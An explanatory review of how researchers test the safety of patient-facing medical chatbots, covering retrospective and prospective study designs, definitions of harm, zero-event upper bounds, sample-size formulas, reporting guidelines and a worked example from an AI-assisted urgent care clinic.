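# Testing the safety of medical chatbots with real patients: retrospective and prospective studies and their limits

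## Medical chatbots that talk to patients, and two ways to study them

Conversational medical AI is software that holds a dialogue with a patient about symptoms, diagnosis or care. Most current systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces replies in ordinary language. Some clinics have patients use such a system before their appointments. Other patients open a general chatbot at home and describe their problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which proposes a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. The poll found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For these people, the chatbot's answer may determine whether they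 consult a clinician at all. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, reports from British patient-safety workshops held that October that patients now ask chatbots what they once asked Google, and that some use them to critique the treatment plan they have been given.

The systems do different jobs. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic, software from the company K Health takes the patient's history before a video visit. According to Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, the patient answers about 25 questions in five minutes and receives information about conditions with related symptoms, while the physician receives suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals. The software combines a structured chat with an older kind of machine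 learning, not an LLM. Doctronic holds an open-ended text chat and then writes a full clinical note, with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) evaluated it for the company that makes it, in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviewed patients of a Boston primary care practice up to five days before their appointments and gave them a list of possible diagnoses to raise with the doctor, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Other systems only provide information, such as jAImes, a free chatbot on the website of a German foundation for Parkinson's disease. It answers questions about living with the disease from 221 curated documents and is instructed not to diagnose or adjust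 medication. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) studied its first 129 days in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*.

All of these are patient-facing, whereas a clinician-facing tool gives its output only to a professional. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of one such tool for physicians, doctors reported whether it saved them time and helped them decide. The distinction matters for safety because doctors, unlike most patients, know which facts to put into the question and can reject a bad answer before anyone acts on it. K Health's software questions the patient but gives its treatment suggestions to the physician, so anyone reading a study of it should check which part the researchers scored.

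### Why written cases and actors are not enough

Most safety tests of medical chatbots involve no patients, and the simplest involve no conversation either. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) typed 53 standard questions once each into five public chatbots and had five health professionals rate the 265 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The share of safe answers ranged from 62.3% for DeepSeek to 90.6% for Gemini. These results are useful for judging the text, but they do not show what a frightened person would have typed or done next, and Jiang and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence of patient outcomes.

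Researchers also disagree about the format of the questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses in all. The product under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending slower care than the case required. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test was an exam in which the model had to pick one of four letters and could not ask a clarifying question. They tested five general-purpose models on 17 scenarios, presented both in that format and as messages in a patient's style. The objection seems fair, since patients at home don't ask a chatbot to pick from four lettered options. But a researcher who writes a message in a patient's style still decides which symptoms to include.

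*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's own account and a case that somebody has already written up. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, and much of the diagnosis happens as they do so. The paper cites a classic outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues, in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. Tests that use written cases skip this step because they give the model the history ready-made.

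Patient actors are an improvement because the AI has to ask its own questions. Google first tested AMIE this way, and it performed about as well as primary care physicians, and in some respects better. But an actor knows the case and sticks to it. Brodeur and colleagues point out that real patients talk in different ways, vary in health and technical literacy, may be anxious, and can have symptoms that fit no scenario. In their own study, two of the 114 people who began a chat with AMIE wanted help with something other than the complaint in their chart. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern, and the researchers had to exclude both.

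A randomised experiment at Oxford gives the clearest evidence of how much the user can change the result. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. In one, a student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

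When the researchers pasted in the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

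The transcripts show that some correct answers were lost when users described their symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. When the researchers read 30 conversations closely, they found that 16 had opened with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. At least as many correct answers were lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. The percentages imply that in at least roughly three in ten conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer.

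Small differences in wording could have large effects on the advice given. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the humans, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. They were also oddly uniform, either always right or always wrong about what to do in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their scores on a scenario only weakly predicted the humans' choice of action and had no relationship with how often humans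 named a relevant condition. This is a problem for a good deal of current work, which also relies on simulated patients. For example, Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes a test of MIRA, an AI physician, on 500 real emergency department cases in which a second AI agent played the patient.

The Oxford experiment also has limits. Its participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients, without the pain or fear that might make someone more or less careful, and the scenarios covered common conditions. The data come from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. Current models would almost certainly score higher when tested alone, as Bean and colleagues expected, but they left open whether people using them would also do better. The illnesses were fictional, so researchers would need real patients to record injuries from following bad advice.

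### What "retrospective" and "prospective" settle

In a retrospective study, researchers analyze records that already exist, such as chat logs, visit notes and prescriptions. In a prospective study, they fix the question, outcomes and procedures before they collect the data. This lets them gather information that clinics don't record in routine care, such as a patient's opinion of the AI before and after the chat. It also commits them to an outcome before they can see which one would make the product look good. Researchers who use existing records can still set rules in advance, as Zeltzer and colleagues did when they chose their dates and symptoms, but they can't go back and ask anyone a question. In return, they can study a few hundred ordinary visits at fairly low cost, and nobody in those visits behaved differently because of a study.

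Researchers don't always use "retrospective" and "prospective" in the same way. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, the standard guidance on how to write up such research, calls the two words "ill defined" and lists three competing usages. Some epidemiologists, for example, use "prospective" for any study that follows a group over time. STROBE recommends that researchers describe exactly how and when they collected the data.

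Brodeur and colleagues registered their protocol in advance and followed patients forward in time, so their study is prospective by any definition. But the reference diagnosis they used to score the chatbot, AMIE, came from a chart review. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on the most reasonable diagnosis. The results for diagnostic accuracy therefore depend, much as they would in a retrospective study, on what the clinicians wrote down and which tests they ordered.

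The jAImes study is mixed in another way. Lange and colleagues call it prospective in the title, and they defined safety-relevant events beforehand. But they ran their automated check of the conversations once, after the 129 days were over, and clinicians read the flagged ones in the weeks that followed. They describe the evaluation as "conducted retrospectively", and nobody was following the conversations as they happened.

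So the label settles timing, and sometimes only part of that. Three other questions matter at least as much to anyone judging safety.

Most systems produce several kinds of output, and a study may show some to patients or doctors and withhold the rest. Patients in Boston saw AMIE's questions and its possible diagnoses. AMIE also drafted a management plan for each patient, but the researchers stored these plans for later rating and showed them to neither patients nor doctors. The plans therefore could not have hurt anyone, even if a reviewer later judged one dangerous. At Cedars-Sinai, the treatment suggestions went to physicians, who had to scroll down to find them. Zeltzer and colleagues could not establish how often physicians did so.

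A clinician who follows a chat live can interrupt it or correct it minutes later, so a run of uneventful conversations is evidence about the AI and its supervisor together. A medical appointment after the chat gives weaker protection, because the doctor can correct bad advice only if the patient has not already acted on it. Nobody supervised the conversations people had with jAImes, and the service could not step in during an emergency.

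Studies differ in whether chance decides who uses the AI. When patients choose, those who agree to describe their symptoms to a machine may be younger or less ill than those who decline, and if they then do better, the AI may not be the reason. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the AI.

| Study | Timing | What reached the patient | Who was watching | Did chance decide who used it? |
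|---|---|---|---|---|
| K Health at Cedars-Sinai (Zeltzer and colleagues) | Retrospective | Questions and information on conditions | A physician, at the visit after the chat | No |
| Doctronic (Hayat and colleagues) | Retrospective | A text chat | A clinician, at the visit after the chat | No |
| AMIE in Boston (Brodeur and colleagues) | Prospective, with a later chart review | Questions and possible diagnoses | A physician, live | No |
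| jAImes in Germany (Lange and colleagues) | Prospective by its own description; analysis after the period closed | All of its answers | Nobody | No |

The last column is the same for all four, which limits what any of them can establish about the effect of adding an AI. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's summary of the Boston study, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) concede that the study supports no quantitative claim of benefit over the clinic's usual workflow because it lacked a controlled comparison.

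Some randomised studies have taken place outside the laboratory. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. All three groups got a chatbot, so the trial compares chatbot designs but can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) includes groups without access to a chatbot. The researchers first randomised 179 physicians, then randomised the patients of 117 of them, which gave 5,838 completed visits with access and 5,828 without. The remaining physicians' 6,010 visits formed a further group in which no patient had access. Although the study assigned access at random, its data on what patients did after the consultation come from administrative medical records that the clinics kept for their own purposes.

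## Defining harm and deciding how many conversations to study

Before seeing any data, researchers have to write down what will count as harm, who will judge it and how many conversations they need.

Harm from a chatbot happens in several steps, beginning with a wrong statement. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o told a participant who was acting out a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room. A doctor reading the transcript would class this as potential harm, meaning advice that could injure a patient who followed it. A real patient who received the same message might ignore it, or her husband might call an ambulance. Actual harm is an injury or worse outcome that the patient suffers and that the AI contributed to, such as brain damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. Wrong statements should be far more common than injuries, because not every wrong statement is dangerous, and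 not every patient given dangerous advice follows it or is injured by it.

Published studies measure different steps between a wrong statement and actual harm. Hayat and colleagues looked for one kind of wrong statement, hallucinations (diagnoses or plans with no support in the transcript), and reported none in 500 Doctronic encounters. AMIE's record of zero safety stops (interruptions by a supervising doctor under criteria set in advance) mostly measures potential harm, as the supervisor saw it at the time. To learn whether patients acted on advice, researchers have to ask them or look up what they did next. Actual harm takes even longer to assess. Brodeur and colleagues checked for it in two patients who chatted with AMIE and then missed their appointments. The charts showed that both had later followed up with their doctor and had come to no harm from the missed visit.

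Concordance, a common outcome that falls outside the chain, is agreement between the AI's recommendation and the treating clinician's decision. Hayat and colleagues made agreement between treatment plans, judged by an LLM, their primary safety outcome. But agreement rises when the AI repeats a doctor's mistake and falls when it suggests a different, equally good treatment. Concordance is easy to measure and may help reviewers find the cases worth reading, but it's a poor substitute for assessing whether the advice was dangerous.

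### Omissions and excesses

A chatbot can harm a patient without saying anything false. It may fail to ask whether chest pain spreads to the arm, or it may describe heartburn accurately to someone who is having a heart attack. A reviewer who checks the transcript only for false statements will miss these failures. To catch omissions, the protocol has to list the questions and warnings that a safe conversation must contain for each common complaint.

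Advice can also be harmful because it is too cautious. Needless emergency visits waste money and time and lead to tests with risks of their own. A chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would get a perfect score in a study that counts only missed emergencies.

In their test of answers about lung cancer, Jiang and colleagues called an answer unsafe if it played down the need for professional care, failed to say which symptoms needed attention, or caused excessive fear or hopelessness. Their definition was broad enough to also include any answer that failed to state that AI information should not replace a clinician's advice. A missing disclaimer is much less serious than an injury, but the overall percentages don't show how many of the unsafe answers had only that fault.

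Researchers should report missed emergencies as a percentage of the patients who needed emergency care. If 20 of 1,000 conversations are with such patients and the chatbot falsely reassures four of them, it has missed 20% of the emergencies, although this is only 0.4% of all conversations. Researchers should also report the share of non-urgent patients whom the chatbot sent to hospital. Screening patients beforehand limits what a study can find out about missed emergencies. In Boston, clinic staff had already judged that the patients invited to use AMIE did not need emergency care, so AMIE had few chances to miss an emergency.

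### Severity, attribution and follow-up

Reviewers need a severity scale because a night of unnecessary worry and a death should not count equally. A simple scale might separate harm that needs no treatment, harm that needs an extra visit or a new treatment, and harm that leads to hospital admission, lasting injury or death. The cut-offs matter more than the labels because they can change a study's results. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice about recurrent mouth ulcers, found 16 potentially unsafe answers among 150. Excluding the five that the researchers graded as minor lowered the P value for a difference among the five chatbots from 0.565 to 0.078. The researchers disclosed that they did this grading while revising the paper, but a team with a product to sell could make the same change without disclosing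 it.

Deciding whether a chatbot caused a harm is harder than judging how severe the harm was, because patients consult when they are ill, and some will get worse whatever the chatbot tells them. Drug-safety researchers have long had the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how a drug can seem to cause an event that comes from the disease it treats. For example, insulin may look as if it causes heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher. In the same way, a chatbot that attracts people who can't get an appointment may seem to harm them.

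For a single case, researchers can at best give adjudicators (clinicians who judge cases by written criteria) a fixed set of questions. Did the patient do what the AI advised? Would better advice at that moment probably have led to a better outcome? Did anyone else, such as a pharmacist or a relative, give the same advice? Adjudicators will often answer "possibly", so researchers should specify in the protocol, in advance, whether that answer counts. Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether harm is more frequent with the AI than without it.

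The right length of follow-up depends on the harm. A needless emergency visit happens within hours and a missed heart attack usually becomes apparent within days, but a missed cancer may take many months to appear. The eight weeks that Brodeur and colleagues waited before their chart review seem reasonable for the complaints that bring people to urgent care but too short for a slow-growing tumour. Longer follow-up also makes it harder to tell what the chat contributed, because more things happen to the patient in the meantime.

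### Who should judge when the developer pays

Most of these judgments leave room for opinion, and the company that makes the chatbot often pays for the study. Every author on the Doctronic study lists the company's research group as an affiliation. A single physician reviewed the cases in which the AI and the clinician disagreed on the main diagnosis, and could tell which note was the AI's because the AI's notes had a recognisable style.

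The AMIE study had better protection, though not complete independence. Google employees and hospital doctors wrote the paper. Hospital doctors supervised the conversations, and a panel of eight physicians rated the quality of the conversations. Some physicians did both, but none rated a conversation they had supervised. One of the three internists who settled the final diagnoses lists both Google Research and the hospital as affiliations. He was also one of the two doctors who scored AMIE's suggestions against those diagnoses.

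Blinding and multiple raters help. Jiang and colleagues used both, taking the majority view of their five raters on safety. The raters' agreement was 0.893 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But high agreement shows only that the raters applied the criteria in the same way, so they could all be wrong if the criteria are too lenient.

A developer can fund a study without controlling it if an outside institution chooses the adjudicators, holds the transcripts and keeps the right to publish whatever the result. At least two adjudicators should judge each case separately, without knowing whether the advice came from the AI or a clinician, and a third should settle disagreements. The adjudicators should also help define harm, because that is the most important judgment in the study and the developer should not make it alone.

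### The upper bound when nothing goes wrong

Small safety studies often end with no harmful events. This result supports only an upper bound on the rate of harm, meaning the highest true rate compatible with what the researchers saw, though readers may take it to mean that the system is safe.

The calculation is short. Let p be the true probability of a harmful event in one conversation. The probability that one conversation passes without an event is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent of one another, the probability that all n of them pass without an event is (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a clean record becomes less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

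(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which also works for smaller samples. Replacing 0.05 with another number gives the solution for a different confidence level.

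The upper bound on the event rate is about 3% if no events occur in 100 conversations, and about 0.6% if none occur in 500. These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate is higher, which is the error that matters for safety. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for that error, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the equation and the bounds rise to 3.6% and 0.7%. Either is acceptable if the researchers say which they used. Hayat and colleagues describe their bound of 0.7% for hallucinations as one-sided, but 0.7% is the two-sided figure.

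A bound of 3% is not very reassuring. The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the AMIE study. If patients had chatted with AMIE before each one, a true rate of 3% would have meant about 43 safety stops. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 conversations are too few to show that. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no adverse effects.

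Researchers can use the same equation to decide how many conversations to collect. If a harmful event occurs once in every 1,000 conversations, they need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. With 100 conversations, they would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the event, and with 500, about a 39% chance.

Neither clinic study was sized this way. Brodeur and colleagues planned to stop at 100 completed conversations or 200 consenting patients, whichever came first, because the clinic could supply that many and earlier tests with actors had been of similar size. Hayat and colleagues did no power analysis and describe their work as exploratory. These are respectable reasons for the size of a feasibility study, but a sample size chosen for convenience also determines the lowest rate of harm the study can rule out, without anyone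 having chosen that rate.

Carter and Woolson show how to start from a rate of harm instead and work out how many patients to study. Cisplatin, a cancer drug, causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If researchers add a protective treatment and none of seven patients loses hearing, they can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is such a high rate. Someone studying a chatbot has to decide what rate of serious harm would be unacceptable, and for a product with millions of users that rate will be very low.

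Researchers should also plan for a few events to occur. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a study of 3,000 conversations still has about a 26% chance of recording at least one event, and a single event raises the one-sided bound from 1 to about 1.6 per 1,000. For common events, the aim is to estimate the rate rather than rule one out. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide for monitoring animal welfare, gives figures that also apply here. If the true rate is 5%, researchers need 312 observations to expect a one-sided 95% upper limit of 7.5%, and 1,564 for a limit of 6%. Potential harm is often this common in tests of chatbot answers, so a few hundred conversations may be enough to measure it, though researchers would learn very little about injuries from them.

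### Events that reviewers miss

All of this assumes that someone notices every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Reviewers get tired, automated filters miss unusual phrasing (the check used on jAImes missed some events), and a clinic's records may not show that a patient went to another hospital.

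If reviewers catch a share s of events (their sensitivity), the probability that a conversation produces an event they notice is s × p. The equation becomes (1 − s × p)^n = 0.05, and the upper bound is about 3/(s × n). If reviewers catch half of all events, the bound after noticing none in 100 conversations doubles to about 6%, and they need about 6,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of noticing an event that occurs once in 1,000.

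| Conversations, no events seen | Upper bound, one-sided | Upper bound, two-sided | One-sided bound if reviewers catch half | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event if reviewers catch all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.74% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.60% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 95% |

Researchers can estimate sensitivity by planting transcripts with known dangerous advice among the real ones, or by having a second team reread a random sample of the conversations that the first team passed. This estimate is also uncertain. If reviewers find 20 of 40 planted cases, the 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from about 34% to 66%. If sensitivity is 34%, finding no harm in 100 conversations gives an upper bound of nearly 9% on the true rate. Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones. When an event leaves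 no trace in the records, s is zero, and reviewing more conversations will not help.

Related studies often use weak methods to detect harm. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only two of its 11 studies had planned in advance to monitor adverse events. Those two relied mainly on patient-reported side effects or standard questionnaires, and did not actively look for harm from the AI. They and a third study, which reported harms afterwards, found no severe events attributable to the AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the studies did so little to search for harm.

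### Comparing two groups

An upper bound is most useful for events that should hardly ever happen. Many harms occur even without AI, so researchers also need to know whether the AI adds to them. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller with a planned sample of 1,250 patients. The researchers calculated from the rule of three that zero liver events would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 such events in that population even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size and a comparison group from another period.

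For two groups of equal size, the usual formula gives the number of patients needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm researchers expect in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose that 1% of patients come to harm under usual care and researchers want to detect a doubling to 2%. The first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each group needs about 2,300 patients. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the AI still doubles the risk, but each group needs about 23,500 patients.

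Missed events also raise these numbers. Hammad and colleagues explain that random errors in classifying events usually make a real difference look smaller if the errors affect both groups equally. If reviewers catch half the events in each group, rates of 1% and 2% appear as 0.5% and 1%, and the requirement roughly doubles to 4,700 per group. Unequal detection is worse because it can make a difference appear where none exists. If doctors watch only the patients who use the chatbot, they will probably find more problems in that group, including problems that are just as common in the other group.

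The formula also treats patients as independent, which is wrong when researchers assign whole clinics or clinicians to one group or the other. Patients of the same doctor resemble each other because they live in the same area and the same person decides whether to order a test or record a complication. A cautious doctor may catch the AI's mistakes for all of her patients, so her fiftieth patient adds less information than a new patient of a different doctor would. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike those patients' outcomes are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so each group needs about 4,600 patients instead of 2,300, spread over about 92 doctors. Recruiting more patients from the same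 few doctors helps much less than recruiting more doctors.

A study that is too small will often find no significant difference, which is easy to misread as equal safety. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on painful nerve damage from diabetes and detected no difference in safety among them. But all five gave at least one answer that met the researchers' preset threshold for harm, and the researchers caution that their result is not evidence of equivalent safety. To show that an AI is no worse than usual care, researchers have to state in advance how much extra harm they would tolerate and recruit enough patients to rule out more than that.

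### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Several groups have published checklists of what researchers should report. The closest fit for early studies in live clinical care is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, and it covers harm more fully than the LLM checklists do. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should explain how they defined and identified significant errors, and how they identified, analysed and minimised risks to patients. Their results should include the errors, with their rate and apparent causes, and any harm observed, including indirect harm. Comparison groups are optional. Vasey and colleagues wrote the guideline for systems that support human decisions, so it fits a chatbot that prepares a patient for a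 visit better than one that replaces the visit.

Brodeur and colleagues instead followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for LLM research in health care generally (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*). Researchers who follow it describe the qualifications of anyone who made subjective judgments, the instructions those people received, how far they agreed, and the funder's role. If the researchers use patient data, they also report the number of outcome events. But no item is devoted to harm to patients. The item on types of error applies to tasks such as question-answering and summarisation but not to conversation, although Gallifant and colleagues list chatbots elsewhere as a separate task.

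CHART, which Jiang and colleagues used, is a guideline for studies that put questions to a chatbot and evaluate the answers (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*). Researchers have to report how they checked for potentially harmful, biased or misleading responses, how they arrived at the sample size, and whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. CHART covers the chain only as far as potential harm. It doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. Until Huo and colleagues publish extensions for these designs, they advise researchers to combine CHART with the general guideline for the design, such as STROBE for observational studies.

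Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) revised CONSORT, the general guideline for randomised trials, in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. The new version has 30 items and includes material from an older supplement on harms. A new item covers how researchers assessed harms, according to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a summary by a European clinical research network. A separate item requires the results to cover "all harms or unintended events in each group". CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of AI systems, builds on the previous version of CONSORT. It also covers the interaction between people and the AI, the skills users need, and an analysis of error cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. A trial of a medical chatbot therefore needs both documents.

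These checklists make reporting more transparent, but researchers don't always follow them. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed six clinical evaluations and found that they covered a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI. None of the six reported whether any errors had arisen. Even full compliance would not guarantee that a study was sound, and Vasey and colleagues say that following their guideline is no sign of good methods. DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART all let researchers choose the definition of harm, the severity scale, the length of follow-up and the rate of harm that would be unacceptable. Their checklists also don't require researchers to estimate how many events the reviewers missed, or to give an upper bound when the count is zero.

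## Reviewing records after the visit

Once researchers have decided what counts as harm, they can look for it most quickly in records that a clinic already holds. Much of the evidence on AI and real patients comes from such reviews. Brodeur and colleagues describe earlier studies as either retrospective or limited to advice lines, telehealth and intake chats.

Researchers first select a set of visits. For each one, they collect the chat transcript and the parts of the chart that show what the clinician decided. They choose a reference for judging the AI's advice, such as the clinician's decision, a treatment guideline or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. Adjudicators then score the advice using written criteria, and the researchers measure how closely the adjudicators agree. If the adjudicators review only some of the visits, the researchers weight the scores to represent the whole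 set.

Zeltzer and colleagues published enough detail about their review at Cedars-Sinai Connect for a reader to follow each of these steps. K Health's software is mostly not an LLM, so its scores are a poor guide to how current chatbots would perform, but the method would work for any system that leaves a record of its advice.

### Choosing visits and weighting the scores

The researchers selected visits between 12 June and 14 July 2024 for five groups of symptoms, such as coughs and urinary infections. They excluded some, including every visit in which the AI had withheld its advice, leaving 461.

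Each adjudicator spent about 20 minutes on a visit, and each visit needed at least two adjudicators. To save doctors' time, the researchers first sorted the visits automatically. A visit counted as concordant only if the AI and the physician had chosen the same group of diagnoses, the same drugs at the same dose, the same types of laboratory test and the same referrals. There were 262 concordant visits and 199 non-concordant ones. The adjudicators read all 199 non-concordant visits but only 85 of the concordant ones, chosen at random, because the researchers reasoned that full agreement needs less checking. The 684 reviews would have taken about 228 hours at that rate, and reviewing the other 177 concordant visits twice each would have added about 118 more.

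When adjudicators read different shares of the agreements and disagreements between the AI and the physician, the raw totals are distorted, and weighting corrects this. Suppose the two agree in 60 of a clinic's 100 visits and differ in 40. Adjudicators read 20 of the agreements and find dangerous advice in one. They read all 40 disagreements and find it in eight. The raw rate is nine in 60, or 15%, which is too high because disagreements make up two-thirds of the visits they read but only 40% of the clinic's visits. Each agreement they read represents three visits, so the one dangerous case counts as three. The estimate for the whole clinic is (3 + 8)/100, or 11%.

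The Cedars-Sinai researchers counted each concordant visit that the adjudicators read as 262/85 = 3.08 visits, and each non-concordant visit as one. They also weighted each adjudicator's score by one half if two people had reviewed the visit and by one third if three had. When one of two adjudicators called the advice in a concordant visit potentially harmful, the total therefore rose by 1.54 visits. The published counts are fractions for this reason, such as 12.7 visits with potentially harmful advice from the AI. Because a visit adds less to the count when adjudicators disagree, it would be useful for a safety study to also report how many visits had advice that at least one adjudicator considered potentially harmful.

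Reviewing only a sample of the concordant visits saved time but made the estimate less certain. A single sampled visit that every adjudicator called potentially harmful would have added 3.08 visits, or about a quarter of the AI's total. A small sample can also miss rare errors that the AI and the physician share. If seven of the 262 concordant visits had involved dangerous advice, a random sample of 85 would still have had about a 6% chance of including none of them.

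### The scores at Cedars-Sinai

Adjudicators scored the AI's advice and the physician's decisions on the same four-point scale. They rated advice as optimal if the diagnosis was appropriate and the treatment followed guidelines. They rated prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection as inadequate. Potentially harmful decisions included prescribing a drug despite a known allergy and failing to send a patient with COVID-19, fatigue and shortness of breath to an emergency department. The table gives the weighted results, with 95% confidence intervals for the last row.

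| Score | AI's advice | Physician's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% (1.4 to 5.2) | 4.6% (2.9 to 7.3) |

The intervals in the last row overlap, but a paired comparison is more informative because the adjudicators scored the AI's advice and the physician's decisions for the same visits. They rated both as potentially harmful in 1.8% of visits (about eight), only the AI's advice in about four, and only the physician's decisions in about 13. The difference favours the AI but rests on very few visits.

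The two percentages also describe different things, because the physicians' decisions reached patients, while the AI's treatment suggestions went only to the physicians. The 2.8% is therefore an estimate of how often patients would have received dangerous advice from the AI without a physician reviewing it first. The researchers had no follow-up data, so they could not say whether any patient in either group was injured.

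Adjudicators also noted why one side had done better. Physicians lost marks most often for skipping a laboratory test or scan, or for treating without good grounds. The AI lost marks most often for sending people to an emergency department unnecessarily, including young, healthy patients with COVID-19. In some visits, patients contradicted what they had told the software, for example about being short of breath, when they spoke to the physician. Adjudicators had the transcript of the video visit, so they marked the AI down for missing facts it had never received. This is unfair as a test of the software's reasoning, but it seems right as a test of safety, because a patient who relied on the software alone would have received the wrong advice.

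### How far to trust the adjudicators

The adjudicators were four physicians with at least ten years' experience. They did not know who the patient or the treating physician was, but they could tell the AI's structured recommendations from the physician's looser notes. K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted the data and took part in the adjudication. Cedars-Sinai was also in a joint venture with the company. An economist at Tel Aviv University and a Cedars-Sinai physician designed the study, and academic and hospital authors led the interpretation. This division of roles protects the analysis from bias more than it protects the scores. The researchers could have reduced the risk of biased scoring with little effort by having someone outside the scoring team rewrite both sets of recommendations in one format and remove the source.

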